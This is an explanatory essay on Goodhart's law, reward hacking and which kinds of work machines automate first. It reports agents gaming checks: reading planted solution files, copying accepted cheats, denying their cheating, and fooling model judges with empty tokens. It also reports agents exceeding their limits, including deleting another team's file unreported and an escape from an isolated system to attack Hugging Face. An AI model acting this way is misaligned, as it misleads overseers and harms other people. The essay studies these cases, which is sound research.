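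An optimiser generally picks the option with the highest measured score among those it can reach. If the measure and the true aim rank all these options alike, that option is also the best. If they agree only on the ordinary options, the outcome depends on how far beyond them the optimiser can go. OpenAI describes an image classifier that was meant to detect disease in X-rays but learned to recognise which hospital had taken them. This worked on the training images but would fail on patients from elsewhere.

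Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The popular form of Goodhart's law is too strong. Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a test in which luck matters as much as ability, and hires the top scorer. If luck and ability are both normally distributed, the top scorer among 10 applicants will on average be 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in ability, and the top scorer among 1,000 will be 2.3 above it. The winner's score exaggerates his ability in both cases, but the larger pool still yields a better employee. A larger pool does harm only if some applicants can score highly by means that have little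 to do with ability, such as stealing the answers, because it is more likely to include them.

### Agents that cheat

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats its purpose. There are many chances to study it in AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, because their work is so often checked automatically.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one scenario in which an agent has to free up space in a storage area that several teams share. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. This met the request but defeated its purpose.

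| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be chance. Small gaps are weaker evidence of a real difference, since the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

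Other tests had found cheating at every developer they covered. The UK AISI counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found cheating in at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks that take a person eight hours or more. A developer who counted only passes would therefore have overestimated how much of this work the agents could do without cheating.

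In these studies, a person or another model has to decide afterwards what counts as cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) proposed planting an opportunity to cheat in advance, so that a program can record whether an agent takes it. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied this to 89 programming tasks. They added a folder containing each task's reference solution and hidden tests, with a note explaining what the files were for, and software logged every access. They ran five models under five sets of instructions, for a total of 2,225 runs that cost about $2,500.

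Without a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5 percent of runs. A general request to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9 percent, and an instruction not to open solution or test files reduced it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in 47.7 percent of runs without a warning and 59.8 percent with the general request, a rise that could be due to chance. When told specifically not to read the folder containing the planted files, it still did so in 16.3 percent of runs. Across the models, cheating was more common on harder tasks, and in half of the runs where a model cheated, it first did so in the first quarter of the run.

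The cheating rates without a warning probably overstate dishonesty. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the file with the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it. A run with GLM-5.2 is harder to excuse, because the model was told not to read the folder's contents and reasoned that it could still run the programs inside. In other respects the figures are too low, because the software could detect only the planted cheats.

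Wiener's distinction fits these results well. An instruction not to open a folder works as a preference because it makes opening the folder less likely. Denying the agent permission to open it would be a constraint. But designers can add constraints only for the cheats they foresee, and constraints can have flaws. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from an isolated computer system and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to have no contact with one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

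Contact between agents matters even without an escape. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code was faulty, and an honest solution failed it. The agent could report the fault, submit honest code that failed, or write code specially to pass the test, which its instructions forbade.

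When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Telling the agents what the measure was made them much more likely to aim at it. When agents working alone were given the sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it.

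More agents cheated once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted. The table shows the share of agents that cheated, by the number of accepted cheats they could see.

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

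An accepted cheat might spread because it signals permission or because it supplies working code. Vaid found evidence for both. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying of the same code fell from 96 to 68 percent, so most agents still copied a cheat they knew had been rejected. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figure was 39 percent.

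In 12 networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without warnings. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

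No honest solution can pass in Vaid's design, so agents lose more by being honest than they usually would. Many of the detailed experiments also used only one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The experiments show how readily cheating can spread, but a company cannot use them to predict how often its own agents will cheat.

Rates of cheating generally do not carry over from one test to another. When Roth and colleagues gave four of their models two older tests, the models cheated in 78 to 100 percent of tasks on the one with contradictory checks and in at most 2 percent on the other. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four on the planted files and least often on the contradictory checks. User reports add little precision. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents. An automatic classifier labelled 217 as reward hacking, but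 nobody has verified them or knows how many tasks went well.

The evidence settles one point between Wiener and Samuel. Vaid's agents were instructed not to cheat, and many cheated anyway. This is closer to the djinnee than to the monkey's paw, because the people had said what they wanted. They had put two intentions into the machine, a rule in its instructions and a habit, learned in training, of passing checks, and had not ensured that the rule would take precedence.

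Training models not to cheat has its own difficulties. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, a model that learned to cheat in an Anthropic experiment also produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misbehaviour. Further training on people's judgements made it behave well in conversation but not in programming. The researchers then tried telling the model during training that exploiting the checks was allowed, in the hope that it would not learn from cheating to break rules more generally. Anthropic has since written that reducing reward hacking in training gets harder as models advance. But its newer model cheats less than its predecessor in Gray Swan's test, 4.1 percent against 14.1 percent, so more capable models do not necessarily cheat more.

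### An expert critic

For tasks without a formal measure, such as translation, Wiener proposed that a human expert correct the machine's exercises. He wrote that the real test of a translation is whether its readers get the same impression as readers of the original, but nobody knew how to turn that test into rules.

Wiener did suggest a partial test, in which one machine translates an English text into Danish, a second, independent machine translates it back, and somebody checks whether the result is equivalent to the original. He called this test necessary but not sufficient. The two machines could score perfectly without translating anything if the first left the text in English and the second left unfamiliar words unchanged.

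Two other details of his proposal look modern. He wrote that the machine could offer the expert many versions of a sentence to choose from, instead of one finished translation. He also wrote that the machine might eventually store enough instruction in its memory to work without the expert, except for an occasional refresher course.

Developers now train language models in much this way. Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that a simulated robot could learn a backflip from about 900 human choices between pairs of short video clips, though nobody had written a formula for a good backflip. For a language model, the usual procedure has four steps:

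1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request.
2. A person chooses the better one.
3. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers that people choose.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

The third step turns choices into numbers with a simple formula:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

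If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts a 73 percent probability that a person prefers A. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so surprising choices change the scores most. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no person has seen. It has the same role as Wiener's machine that has absorbed its instruction.

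The fourth step usually includes a safeguard against exploiting the scores:

training reward = score − β × ln(probability under the new model / probability under the original model)

Suppose β is 0.5 and the new model has become 20 times as likely as the original to write an odd answer. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the answer loses 0.5 × 3, or 1.5 points. If the judge gave it a 3, it ends up with 1.5, less than an ordinary answer that scores 2 and is no more likely than before. The penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind of text that people used to train the judge.

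The method greatly extends the range of tasks a machine can learn, because people can often recognise a good result that they cannot define. But the judge learns what people prefer when they look at an answer, which is a proxy for what is good for them. In one OpenAI experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

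### Fooling the judge

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how quickly a reward model, which is trained to score answers as people would, becomes unreliable when answers are optimised to score well on it. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of human opinion. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised answers against the smaller ones and checked the results with the large one. Both scores rose at first, but with further optimisation the smaller model's score kept rising while the large one's fell.

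One of their methods was to generate n answers and keep the one the small judge liked best. The true score approximately followed a formula:

true score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far the selection moves the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the judge. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the best of 10 answers has a true score of 0.90, the best of 1,000 scores 1.25, and the best of a million scores only 1.02. In the experiment, larger judges and more training data delayed the decline. As in the bottle factory, pushing the measure higher stops helping past some point, but here nobody knows that point in advance. The experiment used a model in place of people, so it is better evidence that true scores rise and then fall than of how large the fall would be with people.

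In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse whatever they said. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Users rated honestly, so using human judges does not remove the problem that Wiener saw in formal measures. He had asked for an expert judge, and a user who enjoys agreement is not an expert on whether the advice was good.

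Developers have since tried to make judgement more specific with rubrics, which are lists of criteria with points attached. For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), 262 physicians wrote criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, and a language model checks which of them an answer meets. Suppose a rubric for chest pain gives 8 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 4 for asking when the pain began, and deducts 9 for advising the user to wait until morning. An answer that only recommends an ambulance earns 8 of 12 points, or 67 percent. One that asks when the pain began but advises waiting scores −5, which counts as zero.

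*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) used such lists in training and got better results than with a model judge that gave each answer one overall rating. A rubric lets a few experts supply criteria for a great deal of practice, and other people can read and dispute it. But it is still a proxy, and a model can earn every point while giving bad advice about something the physicians did not list.

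The model that applies the rubric can also make mistakes. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that model judges often marked an answer correct when it contained only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". The researchers discovered this when a model in training stopped solving problems and wrote only such phrases. They reduced the weakness by training a judge on examples of these empty answers, but this fix requires someone to notice the trick first.

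By 2026 model judges could be very accurate in narrower roles. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer that read the submitted code approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, even though a label nearly always said that the reviewer had rejected it. UK AISI's automatic monitor, which reads a model's reasoning and actions for signs of cheating, may still miss some cases after several rounds of improvement, so the institute treats its counts as minimums.

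Judging a model is also harder if the model has learned about judges. OpenAI uses the term reward-seeking for a model that forms an idea of what its grader rewards and acts on it, whether the grader is a reward model, a test or a monitor. Such a model may seek the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect another aim, for instance by avoiding retraining. Its good behaviour under observation would be poor evidence of what it does when it believes nobody is checking. Wiener's translation machine, by contrast, could only offer sentences to its teacher and did not model the teacher's habits.

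### How machine translation turned out

In 1964 Wiener thought the best hope for translation was a machine supervised by an expert. The expert would still be needed but would get through more text than before. Wiener saw no prospect that linguists would write rules complete enough for a machine to work alone.

Wiener was right about the rules. In 1966 a committee of the American National Academy of Sciences found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and public funding in the United States collapsed. Progress came around 1990, when IBM researchers had a computer estimate how words correspond from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. As Wiener expected, human experts taught the computer, but they did so beforehand, by translating millions of sentences for other purposes.

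In 2002 the field also acquired a formal measure, BLEU, introduced by IBM researchers. It counts how many words and short phrases of a translation also occur in a human one. Its designers had to guard against cheating from the start. If the human version is "The cat is on the mat", a machine that writes "the" seven times would score 7 out of 7 by a simple count. BLEU therefore credits a word only as often as it occurs in the human version, which reduces the score to 2 out of 7.

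BLEU helped researchers compare translation systems quickly, but it worked less well as a training target. When Google introduced neural network translation in 2016, its researchers also tried training the system directly on a score similar to BLEU. The BLEU score for English to French rose by about one point, but human raters saw no improvement. The network itself, which had learned from existing translations, was much better than the previous system.

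General-purpose language models later overtook most specialised translation systems. In 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the winners in 9 of 11 language pairs at the annual machine translation competition, where people judged the output. Wiener's forecast was therefore too pessimistic for ordinary text, which machines now translate in enormous quantities with no expert involved.

His reason for keeping the expert still holds for some documents. He warned that when an important decision depends on a translation, even a small chance of error may have disproportionately serious consequences. Suppose a system makes one serious mistake in every 10,000 sentences. A restaurant menu of 50 sentences has a 0.5 percent chance of containing one, and a diner may order the wrong dish as a result. A treaty of 2,000 sentences has an 18 percent chance, and a mistake there could matter far more, yet it would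 barely change an average quality score.

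## Whether measurable work has been automated first

Machines learned to translate ordinary text from millions of existing translations, and training them on a formal score barely helped. This fits poorly with the view that a clear measure of success determines which tasks machines can take over. If that view is right, tasks with a quick, clear check should have been automated before tasks without one. Wei's verifier's law and Karpathy's argument about verifiability both imply this order, though Wiener did not predict one. Testing the prediction requires scoring tasks for measurability without looking at what machines can already do, then comparing the scores with the order in which tasks were automated.

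### Scoring tasks in advance

In 2017 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell listed what makes a task suitable for machine learning. It should have well-defined inputs and outputs, many digital examples, and clear feedback on definable goals. It should tolerate some error and change slowly. It should not require long chains of reasoning, an explanation of the answer or physical dexterity.

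Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, scored 18,156 tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, for their suitability for machine learning. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Suitability for Machine Learning Rubric* lists 23 criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. Most occupations included some suitable tasks, but few consisted entirely of them, so firms would usually have to redesign jobs to benefit. Average scores for occupations ranged only from 2.78 for massage therapists to 3.90 for concierges and mechanical drafters.

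A task could score high on this rubric because it has plentiful data or needs no manual work, rather than because it has a clear measure. Even a perfect forecast would therefore not have shown that measurability was the reason. One criterion is also out of date, since long chains of reasoning counted against a task in 2017, but by 2026 machines were proving theorems in papers of nearly 200 pages.

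Tyna Eloundou and colleagues later scored tasks for exposure to language models, based on whether a model could speed up the work, not whether anyone could measure the result. They estimated that about 80 percent of American workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, mostly tasks for which the model would need additional software. Exposure is also much more common than use. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) cites an estimate that AI's skills overlap with work worth 11.7 percent of American wages, compared with 2.2 percent for skills where people have visibly adopted it.

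In early 2025, Anthropic assigned about 37 percent of conversations with its Claude models to computer and mathematical occupations, which employ about 3 percent of American workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to other groups. The losses were concentrated where people used AI to replace work rather than assist with it. The exposed occupations included programming, which has automatic tests, and customer service, which has looser measures such as ratings, so the pattern does not isolate measurability as the cause.

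Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, argued that tasks are harder to automate if they depend heavily on context and have no objective measure from which a machine could learn. He therefore lowered the upper limit of his forecast for AI's contribution to productivity over ten years from 0.66 percent to below 0.53 percent. The ten years are not over, and a small gain could have other causes, such as slow adoption.

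### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Catalini and colleagues separate two questions that the earlier scores ran together: what it costs a machine to do a task, and what it costs a person to check the result. In words, their two formulas are:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / (computing power × knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × delay before the outcome is known / expert's experience

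Difficulty here means roughly how many things somebody would have to measure to solve the task. Knowledge includes public knowledge and a firm's private data. A firm automates a task when automating it costs less than the human wage. People can afford to verify the task when verifying it costs less than their verification budget, which is the most they would pay for a check.

Suppose the wage and the budget are both 50, computing power times knowledge is 10, and the expert's experience is 4. If a fault in a tiled floor shows up after 2 units of time, checking the floor costs 50 × 2 / 4, or 25. If a mistake in a pension plan shows up after 20 units, checking the plan costs 250. The other figures in this invented example are calculated the same way.

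| Task | Cost to automate | Cost to verify | Catalini and colleagues' zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug in well-tested code | 10 | 5 | Safe industrial |
| Drawing up a pension plan | 20 | 250 | Runaway risk |
| Tiling a floor | 200 | 25 | Human artisan |
| Choosing a chief executive | 300 | 375 | Pure tacit |

The measurability gap is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to verify. In this example both shares are 50 percent, so the gap is zero. But a firm would automate the pension plan even though it couldn't afford to check the result. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can fail to reflect such tasks, because manual work that is easy to check offsets them. If computing power grows tenfold, all four tasks become cheap to automate and the gap rises to 50 percentage points.

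Verification may also become more expensive. In the model, people gain experience by doing routine work or practising on simulations, and lose it at a constant rate. If routine work takes 0.4 of their time, they do no other practice and the rate of loss is 0.1, experience settles at 0.4 / 0.1, or 4. If machines take over three quarters of the routine work, it settles at 1. Every check then costs four times as much, and even checking the tiled floor, at 100, exceeds the budget. Simulated practice could make up for the lost work.

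Firms might use a second AI system as the checker, but this works poorly if the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 10 jobs in 100 wrong. A checker that catches nine out of ten errors leaves one. But if the checker makes the same mistakes as the agent on eight of those jobs, at least eight errors remain, and the firm may believe the work is safe.

The model is more useful for thinking about trust than for testing the order of automation. In its equations, an expensive check does not delay automation, so machines take over pension planning long before floor tiling. The verifier's law would suggest nearly the opposite order. Catalini and colleagues also define "agent measurability" as the share of tasks that machines can do for less than the human wage, which makes it true by definition that machines automate measurable tasks first. A real test would need a separate estimate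 of each task's difficulty, made beforehand.

### Open problems in mathematics

Research mathematics is the best evidence for the prediction that measurable work is automated first. A proof is either valid or not, and a computer can check every step if the proof is written in the language Lean. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models.

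Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, analysed an earlier wave, the 722 papers that OpenAI released on 6 October. These covered 372 open problems. The model had fully solved 63 percent of them and solved special cases of another 27 percent. Each result took an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had set the model about 4,000 problems, so it made some progress on 9 percent of them. The number attempted is valuable because it shows how often the model failed. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in August, at under $2,000 each, Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not disclosed how many problems it had spent that much on without success.

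Counterexamples settled only 21 percent of the problems in the October release. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, they made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of recent human ones. Counterexamples should be unusually common if ease of checking also decided which mathematical problems were solved first, because a claim about all whole numbers may need a long proof, but a single number can refute it.

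Some results also had no automatic check. Leech and colleagues report complete Lean proofs for 42 percent of the October problems. Mathematicians had to read the arguments for the others, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. A model can therefore apply skills learned on checkable problems to work that no program has checked.

Checking also requires preparation. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody must first translate the problem correctly into that statement. Left to Solve, a website that invites people's AI agents to attack open problems, lists 57,410 problems, and 1,939 of them, or about 3 percent, have a statement in Lean. Epoch AI, a research group, avoids this translation in one of its benchmarks by choosing open problems for which it can write a program to check any proposed solution.

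Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) examines another popular target, the problems left behind by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős stated some of them ambiguously, and Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about them, had to work out the most sensible version of each. According to Quanta Magazine, 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but some of these had been solved years before. The number marked as solved can therefore rise quickly partly because people are finding old solutions in the literature.

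A clear standard of proof made this progress possible, but it couldn't be used to predict when the progress would come. Mathematicians had such a standard more than two thousand years before any machine could meet it on problems like these. Leech and colleagues recall that five years before the October release, AI systems struggled with word problems from primary school.

### Programming and the speed of progress

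Programming is the other obvious success, because developers can test code as often as they like. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is speeding up AI development. During the 11-week assessment, METR's researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

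Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

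Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative view that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. He adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the result applies to more complex work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so METR had to leave it out.

METR's finding is consistent with the prediction but doesn't test it, because there is little evidence about hard-to-measure tasks to compare it with. The benchmarks Wei cites have the same problem. Progress on hard-to-measure tasks could be slow, or it could be fast and go unnoticed.

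Indirect evidence suggests that the less measurable part of research has not kept up. In an analysis of Anthropic's figures, Kwa, a METR researcher, treats work other than coding as a possible bottleneck, though some colleagues disagree. If researchers spend half their time writing code, and every result needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant, free code could at most double their output. In the discussion of Kwa's post, one reader wrote that faster coding allowed more product ideas to be tested, but that good ideas turned up about as often as before.

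### Office work

The newest models do well on routine office work but have not reached the top of the scale. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes.

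These scores suggest that, when two tasks can both be scored, the one most people would call harder can be easier for machines to master. They don't establish that measurable work is automated first, because the tests use different scales and a test of computer use also needs some way of deciding whether the model succeeded.

Results from an earlier generation of AI even point the other way, with AI helping on loosely measured work and doing harm on work with an exact check. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some consultants at Boston Consulting Group access to GPT-4. On tasks such as proposing ideas for a new shoe, where graders judged the answers, consultants with GPT-4 did much better than those without it. On another task, which had a right answer based on a company's figures and interviews, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to find that answer.

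Developers have since trained models heavily on problems with exact answers, and this has probably changed the order in which tasks are automated. In 2023 a model's strengths depended mostly on what people had written down, but by 2026 they also depended on which answers a program could check.

Human judges may miss part of the result even when they grade it honestly. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Harang Ju and Sinan Aral in which AI assistance raised each worker's output by 50 percent and improved the quality of the text, but made the results much more alike. A judge can tell whether an advertisement is good by reading it alone, but has to read many to notice the loss of variety.

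Longer projects remain difficult for AI models even when the results can be scored exactly. Profit is about as clear a measure as business offers, but all 15 online businesses that leading models started in late 2026 lost money.

### Leaking pipes and passable essays

People still do most of the work by hand in many physical trades that have excellent measures of performance. A plumber can close a repaired pipe, raise the pressure and see within minutes whether it holds. Farmers have long paid fruit pickers by weight.

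Wiener's broad claim does not explain this, but Karpathy's narrower one does, because practice on real pipes is slow and hard to reset. A simulator could help if it accurately reproduced rust, old sealant and awkward corners. Factories have automated much measurable physical work, such as bottle-making, but usually by making every bottle and every movement the same, and engineers cannot standardize people's existing bathrooms in that way.

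Road deaths are a clear measure of driving safety, but they are too rare for developers to rely on alone. A little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven in America, so a company needs hundreds of millions of miles to show that its cars kill fewer people. Developers had to rely on more frequent proxies for safety, such as near misses and hard braking. Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and its successor Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, in one metropolitan area.

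Essays and conversation are counterexamples to the idea that measurable work is automated first. Nobody has written down an objective measure of a good essay, and teachers give the same essay different marks. Yet GPT-3 could write passable articles in 2020, when language models still could not reliably multiply large numbers, a task whose answers any pocket calculator can check.

GPT-3 learned to write from text alone. People arguably supplied a measure only later, when developers used human ratings to make models more helpful. Those ratings explain much of the improvement from GPT-3 to ChatGPT.

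Another explanation, from Catalini and colleagues, is that chat, pictures and short pieces of code spread first because a person can judge each of them in seconds. This plausibly explains why people adopted the machines for these uses, since a reader can reject a bad paragraph more easily than a client can reject a bad pension plan. It does not explain how the machines learned to write.

### Next-word prediction as a game

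A defender of Wiener can reply that GPT-3 did have a clear measure. During training, it assigned a probability to every possible next word or word fragment in a text. Its penalty, like a reward model's, was the negative logarithm of the probability it had assigned to the one that actually came next. If the text is "The cat sat on the mat" and the model gave "mat" a probability of 50 percent, the penalty is 0.69. At 5 percent, it is 3.00.

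This score is exact and automatic, it takes almost no resources to compute, and every digitised word provides another attempt. It also rewards probabilities that match the real frequencies. Suppose the next word is "mat" 70 percent of the time and "floor" the rest. A model that gives them 70 and 30 percent has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that gives them 90 and 10 percent has an average penalty of 0.76. Predicting the next word involves no opponent, but Wiener had already removed that requirement when he extended his claim from games to any function.

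Scoring well can also require a lot of ability. A model that has to predict the name of the murderer on the last page of a detective story will do better if it has followed the clues. Like the pebble-collecting agent in "Reward is enough", it may acquire many skills to improve one simple score.

The reply therefore supports half of Wiener's position, that no machine can learn a function without a measure of success. GPT-3 had such a measure, but it scored how well the model predicted text, not how well it wrote. If six out of ten students get a sum wrong in the same way, the best prediction of a student's next line is that wrong answer. A single misplaced "not" can reverse the meaning of a 2,000-word contract, yet even a penalty of 3 for that word adds only 0.0015 to the average penalty per word. As the model gets better at this prediction game, it more closely resembles the people who wrote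 the text, including their faults.

The other half of the position is harder to defend. Anyone can turn a recorded activity into a prediction game by hiding the next step, such as a diplomat's next word or a painter's next brushstroke. If accuracy in that game counts as a clear measure, every well-recorded activity has one. The amount of recorded material, rather than measurability, would then separate the tasks that should be automated early from those that should be automated late.

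One version of the claim that is still informative is that machines could reach roughly the level of the people they imitate wherever there are enough records, but need a check on the real task to go far beyond it. AlphaGo Zero supports this, since a network trained to imitate experts predicted their moves better than the network trained by self-play, but played worse. Mathematics also fits. If the claim is right, machine-written essays should have stalled near the level of good human writers, but this is hard to check because critics do not agree on what an essay better than any human essay would look like.

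### Telling the explanations apart

At least three things besides measurability could explain what machines learned first: plentiful data, digital form and investment. The four often occur together. Programming has automatic tests, vast public archives, no physical component and heavy investment, so machines' success at it supports all four explanations equally. The table gives rough judgements for work that has some of these features but not others.

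| Work | Quick, clear check | Plentiful records | Fully digital | Heavy investment | Can machines do it well in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Essays and conversation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repairing pipes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Driving | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | In some places |
| Starting an online business | No | Partly | Yes | No | Not yet |

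Predicting which tasks have been automated by whether they can be checked quickly gives the wrong answer for essays and pipes. Whether the work is digital is a wrong predictor only for the online business, where the tests lasted a few days. Five hand-picked rows can't settle which predictor is better, but they show that measurability isn't clearly the better one.

To get better data, raters who know nothing about current AI results could score a random sample of tasks separately on how long the results take to check, how much experts agree, how many records exist and how much of the work is physical. Researchers would add what developers spend on each task, then wait a few years to see which scores predicted the order in which tasks were automated. They would also have to decide what counts as automation, since a machine may be able to do a job long before anyone uses it or loses work to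 it.

A quicker comparison is between programming languages. A rare language can have tests as good as a popular one's but only a thousandth of the public code. If models trained on both sets of tests soon became equally good at both languages, the tests would matter more than the amount of public code.

Left to Solve could provide an actual experiment. Its organisers could pick 1,000 problems that have no Lean statement, write one for a random half, and count how many in each half agents solve within a year. If agents solved 9 percent of the problems with a Lean statement and 4 percent of the others, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. Human referees would have to judge both groups by the same standard, so that the difference didn't merely reflect solutions being easier to count when Lean can check them.

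One small study comes close to the ideal comparison. In August 2025 METR tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests in 38 percent of cases, but none of it was ready to use as it stood, because of problems such as missing documentation, too few new tests and untidy code. The data, digital form and investment were the same for both standards, and the agent did better on the one that a program could check. Repeating the study with current models and a few hundred tasks would show whether that difference has lasted.
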